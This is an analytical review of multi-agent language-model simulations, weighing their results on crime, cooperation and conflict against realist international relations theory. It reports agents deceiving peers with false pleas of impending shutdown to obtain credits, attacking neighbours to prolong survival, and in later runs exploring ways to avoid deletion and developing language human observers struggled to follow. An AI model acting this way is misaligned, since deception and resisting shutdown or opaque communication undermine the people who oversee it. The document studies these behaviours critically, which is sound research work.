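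The number of crimes in a town did not predict how many of its agents survived. Gemini's town had the most crimes, yet all ten of its agents were alive after 15 days, while GPT-5-mini's town had two crimes and lost everyone. Punches cannot kill, so when Grok's town died out, its agents must have run out of energy or lost votes, though Akkil and colleagues do not say how many died in each way. Theft and arson may have hastened those deaths, but Gemini's agents also robbed one another and burned buildings, and none of them died.

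Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They ran each configuration several times and published one representative run per town. The exact figures varied between runs, but the general character of each town stayed the same. To save money, they used cheaper models instead of each developer's flagship, and they note that the flagships might behave differently. The version of Grok they used did not reason step by step before acting.

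### Who committed the crimes in the mixed town

Emergence AI's blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237 explicit violations. The paper's total consists of 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other acts that appear to be violence. Neither document explains the difference of 115.

Threats may explain part of the gap. The project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, lists intimidation among its measures of crime, while the paper's definition covers only punching, theft and arson. But the paper does not apply this definition strictly, because one of its 237 violations is a threat by an agent that never punched anyone. Akkil and colleagues also give an agent called Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another, and using the higher figure would close about a quarter of the gap. The rest is unexplained, so the mixed town's total is uncertain by about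 a third.

Neither total shows how concentrated the crime was. On the paper's count, Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 percent. Anchor, one of the other eight agents, also ran on Gemini, but only 0.6 percent of its actions were violations, compared with 7.8 percent of Flora's. Akkil and colleagues conclude that crime rates depend on the model and not the role. Their best evidence is Kade, the risk researcher, which offended in 3.6 percent of its actions running on Grok in the Grok town and in 0.07 percent running on Claude in the mixed town. But the thirteenfold difference between Flora and Anchor suggests that an agent's role, or what happens to it during the run, also matters a great deal.

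Grok's agents had a crime rate of 4.6 percent in the town where every agent ran on Grok and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of law-abiding neighbours, but the two figures cover different sets of characters. The first averages all ten, while the second covers only the three that ran on Grok in the mixed town: Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. Much of the early fighting in the Grok town involved Anchor and Flora, which both ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fair test would compare the same three characters in both towns.

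Even if the drop is real, norms may not be the cause. The fighting in the Grok town spread by retaliation. Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back at once, and about an hour later Flora stole from Anchor, who responded with a threat. Ten agents that all retaliate can keep such exchanges going more easily than three living among less violent neighbours.

Claude's agents, by contrast, committed slightly more crimes in the mixed town than in their own, three rather than none. Kade committed all three, the only violations among the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions in the mixed town. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's acts look more like retaliation than a gradual decline in standards. Still, they show that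 a clean record among peaceful agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour under attack.

Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. The company's blog post gives a simpler explanation, that the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

### Deception in the town without crime

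Punches and thefts are easy to identify in the log because each has its own tool. Agents lie in ordinary speech, so Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then checked the flags against the record of credits and votes. The check was needed because the classifier had flagged some agents for truthfully reporting that others had robbed them or burned buildings. It confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town.

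The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. In nearly all of them, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits to spend. Another 11 flags in that town concerned experiments in which agents agreed to spread false claims and measure the response. Akkil and colleagues left those out of the count because it is debatable whether an announced experiment is a violation.

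The number 18 overstates how often this happened, because a false plea sent to five agents counts as five deceptions. All 29 flags in the Claude town come from about six episodes. Claude's agents also all survived to the end, so they had more time to deceive than Grok's did.

The rules help explain why the agents committed no crimes but told many lies. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the prompts and founding constitution they reproduce warn only against violence, theft and arson. They define this category of deception as conduct that breaks no explicit rule, so an agent could follow the written rules exactly, lie for credits and commit no crime. The crime count may therefore measure obedience to warnings more than goodwill towards the other agents, who lose a credit whether another agent steals it or lies to get it.

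### Two agents with no food

In the towns, an agent cannot kill another directly. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents that option. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents roam a grid looking for food. Their agents ran on language models, used up energy as they moved, and died when it ran out. An agent could share energy with a neighbour, or "attack and kill" the neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami did not give the agents a goal or tell them to survive, but they did explain in the prompt that agents would die without energy.

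In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere on the grid. Standing still used one unit per step, so an agent that did nothing would last about 20 steps. Killing the other agent at the start would add up to 20 units and roughly double that time. The killer would still run out of energy, but the agents saw only a small area around themselves and did not know the grid had no food. As far as they could tell, an attack would give them more time to search for some.

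Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models, first with the standard prompt and then with one sentence added: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows how often trials included an attack or sharing.

| Model | Attack, standard prompt | Attack, game prompt | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
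| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami write that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking only under the standard prompt, which contradicts their table.

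Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number, but their other figures support this. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 shared in 16.7 percent of trials and averaged 0.333 shares per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Five trials with no shares and one with two would give exactly these figures. The sharing figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini under the game prompt also fit six trials.

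If so, the 83.3 percent for GPT-4o means five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 percent to nearly 100 percent. The fall to 16.7 percent is a drop from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, chance alone would divide six attacks between the two prompts at least that unevenly about 8 percent of the time. The models that never attacked are also hard to judge, because a model that attacks in a third of such trials would still complete six without an attack about 9 percent of the time.

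Masumori and Ikegami read the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play, since the model attacked less when told it was playing. But the added sentence could have reduced attacks in other ways, for example by making GPT-4o expect a friendlier story. And if a single sentence can remove most of a model's attacks, the 83.3 percent figure describes GPT-4o's behavior under the prompt used to measure it. A later section covers other evidence on how models behave when they believe a scenario is real.

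A second experiment in the same study weakens the case for a general survival instinct, because the models that attacked when starving were not always the ones that refused to die for a task. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the starvation trials, walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1-mini never attacked, but it followed the instruction in only a third of the poison trials, compared with all of the trials where the path was safe.

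The starvation trials also don't show that scarcity caused the attacks, because Masumori and Ikegami didn't compare them with trials of the same two agents in the same positions with food within reach. They ran larger simulations with food, in which GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, but those had many more agents and allowed them to reproduce, so the rates are not comparable. The 2017 apple game included such a comparison, which makes it the better experiment for testing the effect of scarcity.

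### How the press and the OECD presented the towns

Most coverage of Emergence World emphasised the collapse of Grok's town. The headline of IFLScience's *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World* described an "extremely violent crime spree before society collapsed". In Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) called Claude "the safest" and reported in the headline that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone "extinct within 4 days". Readers of such headlines could easily assume that the crimes killed the town, but two other towns fit that explanation less well. GPT-5-mini's town also died out, with only two crimes, and Gemini's had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's but no deaths.

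Claude's town was the "safest" as measured by punches, thefts and fires, and everyone in it survived. But it also had the highest count of false pleas for credits, which might matter more to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with money.

Desmarais (2026) wrote for Euronews that agents "descended into violence, death and theft when left to their own devices". The agents had no human supervisor, but their prompt urged them to act, their job descriptions encouraged confrontation, and they had a list of physical acts that would restore their Influence. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) included one of the facts missing from the Euronews article, that the researchers had given the agents the tools for the forbidden acts to see what would happen.

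The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the towns, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026). The entry classes the experiment as an "AI Incident", the category for harm that has already happened, rather than a hazard, which is harm that might happen, and cites harm to "virtual communities and property". An AI system wrote this justification, and a notice on the page warns against treating it as the OECD's official view. Still, the classification does not separate simulated harm from real harm. A fire in Emergence World closes a simulated building for four hours, and nobody outside the simulation loses anything. Anyone using the monitor to count real harms from AI would have to remove this entry by hand.

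Emergence AI's own list, *Emergence coverage*, contains 47 pieces of coverage about the first set of towns and 42 about a second set that followed in September 2026.

### Whether long runs reveal what short tests miss

Emergence AI built the towns because it believes ordinary tests of AI agents, which last minutes or hours, miss behaviour that develops over weeks. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the researchers think the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct traits.

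The timing of the crimes mostly contradicts that explanation. In the Grok town, the first punch came within hours of the start, and five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues report that Gemini's crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate, although the company's blog post describes repeated escalation late in the run. They also found that the towns clearly diverged within the first week. A one-day test would have been enough to distinguish the Grok town from the Claude town.

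Other behaviour took time to appear. Flora burned 3 buildings on day 4 and 12 on day 12. Kade broke no rules until day 10, and the classifier flagged no deception in the Claude town before that day. A short test starting from a fresh town would have missed this behaviour.

On the tenth day Kade faced a neighbour that had burned its home twice, a situation no agent meets on the first day. Kade's behaviour may therefore reflect that situation rather than a hidden disposition that took time to emerge. Researchers could test which matters more by giving a new agent Kade's memories up to that point and watching what it does. If it steals from Flora straight away, a short test with the right starting point would reveal the same behaviour as a long run, with far less computation.

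The September runs do not settle this. Yang's *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes seven identical simulated worlds that ran for 16 days. This time the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario the agents accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Some agents developed a form of language that human observers found hard to follow. When they believed that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. According to the project's repository, the second season would use stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning, but Yang identifies the models only by brand and gives no crime counts. Because the researchers introduced the shocks, these results show more about how agents respond to manipulation than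 about what they do when nobody interferes.

### What the tools, the prompts and the models explain

The opposing view is that the experimenters built the violence into the setup. Loukides made a similar objection to the apple game, and it is stronger here because these agents did not have to discover what an attack does. They read a description of each crime, and of the benefit of punching, and they could imitate human stories in which characters set fires in revenge.

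Even so, Claude's agents had the same tools, warnings and job descriptions, and in the published run they committed no crimes in 15 days. The tools and prompts therefore cannot explain why another town had 683 crimes. Emergence AI deliberately changed only the model, the contrast is large, and the company saw the same general pattern each time it repeated the runs, so it is reasonable to conclude that the choice of model strongly affects crime in this setup.

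That result does not show which differences between the models matter. Claude's developer may have trained it harder to respect written prohibitions. Grok's lack of step-by-step reasoning may have made it quicker to retaliate. Gemini may have been more willing to play a dramatic character, and Akkil and colleagues report that agents in its town sustained elaborate shared stories with no basis in the simulated world. These explanations have different implications for future systems. For example, if Grok's violence came from its lack of step-by-step reasoning, it gives no cause for concern about models that reason before they act.

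The study also cannot show that scarcity, weak law enforcement or the threat of death raises crime, because all five towns started with the same level of each. The same rules led to very different outcomes, and a later section discusses what this implies about realism.

The prompts could still account for much of the violence among the models that committed crimes. Emergence AI used the same wording in every town, so its effect is unknown. The company could remove punching and intimidation from the list of ways to restore Influence, delete the line about revenge and chaos from the arson tool, and run Gemini's town again. If the 683 crimes fell to a few dozen, most of them would have been a response to that wording.

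## Whether the experiments contain the conditions realists name

Chupilkin, a researcher in Oxford's politics department, used the game of attacking or waiting described earlier to test predictions from international relations theory, whereas neither DeepMind nor Emergence AI set out to test realism. The game's instructions rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four language models each played 20 games under each of four conditions, 320 games in all. The table shows how often games ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls a war, how many wars began in the first period, and what share of all agents attacked.

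| Condition | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: two agents, unknown end | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 49% |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 62% |
| Two agents, known end after ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 83% |
| Two agents, public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 26% |

In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other do anything. Of the 29 games that got past that period, 28 stayed peaceful to the end. In the security dilemma, fear can build up as each side reacts to the other's precautions. That cannot have caused the 51 early wars, because the agents decided to attack after reading only the rules.

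The timing also casts doubt on Chupilkin's explanation of why messages reduced war. He credits signalling and reciprocity, but agents could not read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, so no agent had read one when it chose its first move. First-period wars still fell from 51 to 33, and those 18 games account for the whole reduction. Once a game had passed the first period, peace held about as well without messages as with them. The models may have expected talking to help later, or the mention of messages may have made the game sound friendlier.

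When a third agent was added, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49 to 62 percent. Each agent became more likely to attack, which suggests that the war rate did not rise only because there was one more potential attacker. This fits the realist idea that more potential enemies make restraint riskier, though it does not prove that fear was the reason.

### Why the direction is better evidence than the level

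Averaged over the four conditions, war rates ranged from 32.5 percent for Sonnet to 96.3 percent for GPT-5. The gap was even wider in the baseline. The rates below are calculated from the averages and changes Chupilkin reports for each model.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
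| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The baseline rate of 65 percent depends heavily on which models played. It would be 86.7 percent without Sonnet and 55 percent without GPT-5. Leaving out any one model doesn't change the order of the conditions.

The 80 baseline games are 20 repetitions with each of four models, so they also aren't 80 independent observations about AI systems. A twenty-first game with Sonnet would add almost no evidence about how a fifth model would play. If the games were independent, the standard error (how far chance typically moves an estimate) would be about 5 percentage points. Counting each model's rate as one observation raises it to about 22 points, so the games barely narrow down the average rate for AI models in general.

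Comparing each model's war rate with and without a third agent removes much of this uncertainty. Adding the third agent raised the rate by 5, 10, 20 and 30 points in the four models. The average rise is about 16 points, with a standard error of between 5 and 6 even when each model is treated as a single observation. The individual changes are still rough. GPT-5's 5-point rise is one extra war in 20 games, although its rate could hardly have risen further. Four models are also a small sample, and two of them come from OpenAI.

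Some of the difference between models may come from Chupilkin's instructions, which ranked the outcomes but did not say whether rewards add up over the periods. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a successful surprise attack in the first period earns 4 points and ends the game, while ten peaceful periods earn 30 if rewards accumulate. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Sonnet wrote of giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet may have treated rewards as cumulative and GPT-5 may have counted only the final outcome, in which case their war rates partly measure how they interpreted the instructions.

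The game also leaves out most of what realists write about. It ends at the first attack, so the agents never conquer anything, build weapons, retaliate or negotiate a settlement. This matters especially in the three-agent version, where the third agent cannot side with the victim, so an attacker never faces the hostile alliance that, according to Waltz, restrains states.

### Agents that submit to a ruler

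If anarchy causes conflict, conflict should fall once somebody can enforce agreements. Chupilkin's game has no enforcer in any condition, so it cannot test this. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an older simulation, comes closer. It takes up the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people live in a war of all against all until they submit to a common ruler.

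The nine agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations out of date. Each agent began with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede, and if it conceded, it became the robber's subordinate.

In all four runs of the standard version, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39.1 percent of actions before a single ruler emerged to 3.7 percent afterwards. Robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31.2 percent to 1 percent, while farming and trade increased.

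Much of this follows from the rules. A subordinate can never leave its superior, and if the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates come under that agent too. Groups can therefore merge but never split. Eight concessions are enough to put nine independent agents under one ruler, and if leaders keep conceding from time to time, the simulation must eventually reach that state. The rules also forbid subordinates to attack or resist their superior, which accounts for some of the later peace.

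Much of the early violence came from the prompt. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained them and that they could gain food by robbing. Hunger was a weaker motive than the researchers' talk of scarcity suggests. A day's farming yields food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with ten units of land therefore gets an average of five units of food from one day's farming, enough for five days.

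Whether and how quickly a single ruler emerged also depended on technical settings. Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable answers, agents only robbed and resisted, and they submitted late or not at all.

The study shows that language-model agents can move from robbery to submission when submission is permanent. It is weak evidence that authority itself reduces conflict, because the peaceful phase also came later, when agents had longer memories of losing fights. It also leaves out a difficulty that matters to realists, which is that a ruler strong enough to protect everyone could also rob them. This is one reason states have not submitted to a world government, but the simulated agents concede even though the ruler may take whatever it likes from them.

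### When researchers supply the fear

Realists argue that anarchy leads to conflict partly by making the parties afraid. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fear makes agents hostile. The researchers divided the 25 agents of a virtual town into two groups and repeatedly inserted statements of belief into each agent's perceptions and memory. In one condition, the statements described the other group as a threat to the agents' safety and resources, and in another, as a threat to their values and traditions. The remaining conditions combined the two threats or denied both. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for three simulated days per run.

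Psychologists call a material threat, meaning a danger to safety or resources, a "realistic threat". Abdurahman and colleagues relate their results to realism in international relations, but the term does not come from that theory. Material threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as threat to values did (by 0.33 versus 0.16 on a logarithmic scale). When agents already faced a material threat, adding a threat to values made almost no difference. Hostility tended to be lower in the hour after agents from the two groups had met without hostility.

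Realists would expect material danger to matter more, so the result supports their view. But it covers only the step from fear to hostility. Realists claim that the situation itself makes the parties afraid, whereas these agents were afraid because the researchers wrote fear into their prompts.

Abdurahman and colleagues also chose Mistral Small because it has fewer restrictions on hostility than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which showed no hostility or refused to produce it in preliminary tests. The result may therefore not hold for models trained to avoid hostility.

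Tests of the model's internal activity give less support to the material explanation. The researchers identified a pattern of activity for each kind of threat and strengthened it while the model responded to new situations. Both patterns made its responses more hostile, but the effect was larger for threats to values (0.78 standard deviations) than for material threats (0.55). The researchers warn that this technique can carry over unrelated context from the examples used to find the pattern. Still, the two methods give different results about which threat has the stronger effect.

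### The five assumptions, experiment by experiment

The table compares the main experiments with the five assumptions from which Mearsheimer derives competition for power.

| Experiment | Anarchy | Ability to harm | Uncertainty about intentions | Survival as a goal | Strategic calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's apple game | Yes | Temporary removal only | Agents form no beliefs about intent | No, removed agents always return | No, habits learned from reward |
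| Masumori and Ikegami's two starving agents | Yes | Yes, agents can kill | Yes, agents can send messages but not prove them | Not instructed | Possible but not shown |
| Emergence AI's towns | No | Limited, a punch cannot kill | Yes, agents can lie | Yes, among other goals | Varies by model |
| Chupilkin's game | Yes | Yes, but only as a ranked outcome | Yes, agents choose at the same time | No | Yes, in the written reasoning |
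| Dai and colleagues' nine agents | Only until a ruler emerges | Yes, by robbery | Yes, the prompt encourages suspicion | Yes, but glory ranks higher | Doubtful |
| Abdurahman and colleagues' two groups | Not specified | Yes, in acts that agents describe | Little, agents hold a fixed belief about the threat | Not specified | Not tested |

None of the experiments clearly meets all five conditions. Chupilkin's game comes close but leaves out survival. An agent that suffers a surprise attack gets the worst-ranked outcome, but the game then ends for both agents, so neither has a future to protect. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, agents could kill and die inside the simulation, but the question under study was whether they valued survival, so we cannot assume they did when explaining their attacks.

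Dai and colleagues gave their nine agents survival as a goal, but in the published prompt glory ranks above survival, and an agent would rather die than suffer slander. This motive is closer to the human urge to dominate that Morgenthau describes than to the desire to survive that makes Mearsheimer's states compete. If such agents rob each other, the cause may be the desire for glory written into the prompt, and they might keep robbing when a state that wanted only safety would stop.

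Emergence AI's towns do not meet realism's most basic assumption, anarchy, because they had a constitution, a police station and votes on sanctions. Akkil and colleagues also describe a hidden administrator, a separate language-model agent that carried out whatever the town passed. A town could have an offender deleted if seven of its ten agents voted for it. The offender could not resist, and no international organisation has such power over its members.

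That power was hard to use against a large group of offenders. Any four of the ten agents could block a proposal, and five of Grok's agents had already broken the rules by the end of the first day, so those five could have stopped every sanction by voting together. Grok's agents still had an authority able to protect them, which they did not use, even if their town became anarchic in practice. The parties in realist theory have no such authority, so the violence in that town may show how a government fails rather than what happens without one.

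### Different outcomes under identical rules

All five towns began with the same rules, but one had no crimes and another had 683. Akkil and colleagues argue that a high crime count under identical rules suggests the model caused the crimes, not the environment. If they are right, this seems to count against any theory that explains conflict by structure.

The argument is sound for the differences between the towns, but it does not follow that the shared rules had no effect. Finding out what effect they had requires changing them.

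Chupilkin's results show that testing models under a single set of rules can be misleading. In the baseline, GPT-5 went to war in 95 percent of games and Sonnet in none, which on its own would suggest that Sonnet is peaceful. When the models were told when the game would end, all of them, including Sonnet, went to war in every game. Across the 16 combinations of model and condition, the choice of model accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in war rates, the condition for about 34 percent, and differences in how models responded to the same change for the other 21 percent. Other models or conditions would give other shares, but the model and the condition both clearly matter in this game.

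*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives further evidence that structure matters. In its simulation, four language-model agents share a resource for twelve rounds. Cooperation among agents with equal power did not carry over to groups in which some agents had advantages in turn order or in rights to take from the resource.

The towns' institutions also soon diverged. Claude's agents passed twelve measures within the first simulated day, including a tax on inactivity and a system of reputation scores, and added 32 articles to their constitution over the run. Grok's added none before they died. A realist could say that Claude's town had an effective government and Grok's did not, so the two no longer had the same structure. This only partly helps the realist, because the models themselves created the difference. Lawmaking also did not guarantee order, since Gemini's town added 12 articles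 and the mixed town added 15, but both had hundreds of crimes.

The stronger realist reply is that structure works over time and through selection. Waltz argued that competition punishes states that neglect their security, and that other states copy the ones that do well. He did not claim to predict what a particular state would do. His theory allows different actors to behave differently at first, but predicts that those that survive will become more alike.

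The towns could hardly have shown this. In each of four towns, every agent ran on the same model, so deaths could not shift the population from one model to another. No town gained a new agent to replace a dead one. The mixed town approved a newcomer, Lux, but Lux never appeared. If the towns' rules favoured any behaviour, it was remembering to recharge. Aggression did not clearly help agents survive, since the most peaceful town and the town with the most crimes both kept all ten agents.

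If realists can dismiss any peaceful result by saying that selection needed more time, no experiment can count against them. To make their claim testable, they would have to say in advance which behaviour should spread, by what process and over how many rounds. Rendall's objection also applies, because selection may leave peaceful and aggressive actors side by side indefinitely if many different policies are good enough for survival.

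Structure can also shape behaviour much faster than selection can, because agents can read the rules and reason about their consequences. In Chupilkin's known-end games, all four models reached a war rate of 100 percent without any losers dropping out. However, language models' training data includes realist theory, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, suggests that their strategic reasoning comes partly from such literature. Behaviour that matches the theory may therefore be partly imitation.

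Companies and their customers would do much of the selecting among future AI systems, by deciding which models to keep running and which to copy. A developer might withdraw a system that attacks others, even if that system had won a contest over resources. Selection would favour aggression only if the aggressive systems could keep themselves running without their developers, or if their owners profited from the attacks.

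## Whether more capable agents are more aggressive

A toy result is a warning about future systems only if agents fight more as they become more capable. In DeepMind's two games, larger networks attacked more when gathering apples but cooperated more when hunting. The relationship is hard to establish partly because "capability" can mean at least three skills.

### Three skills and what each predicts

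An agent that is better at carrying out attacks, for example because it has better aim, needs less effort for each successful attack. It should therefore attack more often wherever success benefits it, unless its targets improve their defences at the same pace.

An agent that is better at judging whether an attack will benefit it should attack more often in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, and less often where the victim can retaliate or does work that the attacker needs.

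An agent can also be good at finding and keeping agreements. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) says this requires cooperating with partners who reciprocate, resisting those who exploit, and judging whom to trust. This skill should reduce attacks, but only if the agents can communicate, meet again or bind themselves to a deal.

### Fishing from a shared lake

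*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fish die out. Agents that catch ten tons each a month can keep fishing for all 12 months and end with 120 tons each, compared with 20 each if they empty the lake in the first month.

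The researchers tested 15 models in the lake scenario and two mathematically equivalent ones, with five runs of each. Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 never sustained the resource for the full year. GPT-4 did so in 6.7 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 percent and GPT-4o in 53.3 percent.

Agents in GovSim cannot attack each other, and greed does not explain the failures well. If the other four agents keep to ten tons, an agent that takes one extra ton must catch two tons less the next month to restore the lake. Overfishing is therefore a mistake even for a selfish agent, except at the very end or when it expects the others to overfish. Piatti and colleagues found that a model's skill at forming beliefs about other agents correlated strongly (0.83) with how long its community lasted. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which groups of language-model agents drained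 a reserve that selfish agents who planned ahead would have preserved.

Later models do better at preserving a shared resource, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all preserved the resource in every run. GPT-4o had managed this in only about half of its GovSim runs, so the newer version of the game must be easier. Identical survival rates can't show whether GPT-5 is better, but it was more efficient. It harvested exactly as much as the resource could sustain, while the other two reached 81 to 85 percent of the best possible efficiency. But when one agent became a "king" with special rights over the resource and the ability to mislead the others, GPT-5's groups never survived and lasted 2.8 rounds on average.

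Agreements also depend on having enough resources to share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let GovSim agents write and vote on their own binding rules. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five agents.

### Reasoning models and the public good

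The best-known evidence that capability harms cooperation comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, or one that did not. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent earns more by keeping the token unless others respond to its choice. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the punished agent three.

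Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason step by step, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. However, these models differ in much more than reasoning. The study also tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and the model contributed more at higher levels.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how much the agents lost to punishment. Without sanctions, the average agent would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys four tokens, so any shortfall from that amount is due to punishment.

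| Model | Contribution | Tokens earned per round | Approximate loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

At higher effort, o3-mini contributed more and punished more, and at high effort it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have made if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment is the closest thing to an attack in this game, so counting only contributions would miss the rise in conflict. But the high-effort figures come from a single run, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for punishment. The reasoning model o1 punished less than GPT-4o, and it also cooperated less.

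### Models that defect and then sign contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating skill at recognising that defection earns more points from skill at making agreements. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single-round games, every recent model defected almost all the time, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

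The researchers then let the models play repeatedly, hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone could see, or sign contracts with payments for particular actions. In the table, 0 percent is what agents earn if all defect, and 100 percent is what they earn if all cooperate. "After selection" means after a simulation in which models with higher scores gradually replaced the others.

| Available to the agents | All models | After selection | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
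|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% | −13% | 9% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% | 50% | 63% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 24% | 87% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 45% | 106% |

GPT-4o was the most cooperative model when cooperation brought no advantage and the least successful once agreements were possible. It sometimes recognised that one action was best and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The newer models cooperated or defected depending on which was to their advantage, as expected of models skilled at judging payoffs.

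For a realist, repeated play is the mechanism that matters, because it needs no enforcer. Mediators and contracts work only because the software enforces them, and under anarchy nobody does. With repeated play, selection still raised cooperation to 99 percent. But a model that defects in these games cannot destroy its partner, so the partner can always respond.

### Trends across model generations

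Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. Google's models became more cooperative, with Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperating 8.3 percent of the time, 2.5 Flash 28.5 percent, and 3 Flash 56.8 percent. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, falling from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Nano, which is smaller still, had the lowest rate in the study, at 1.5 percent. The larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so OpenAI's decline may be limited to its small models. Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time and its small ones about 40 percent.

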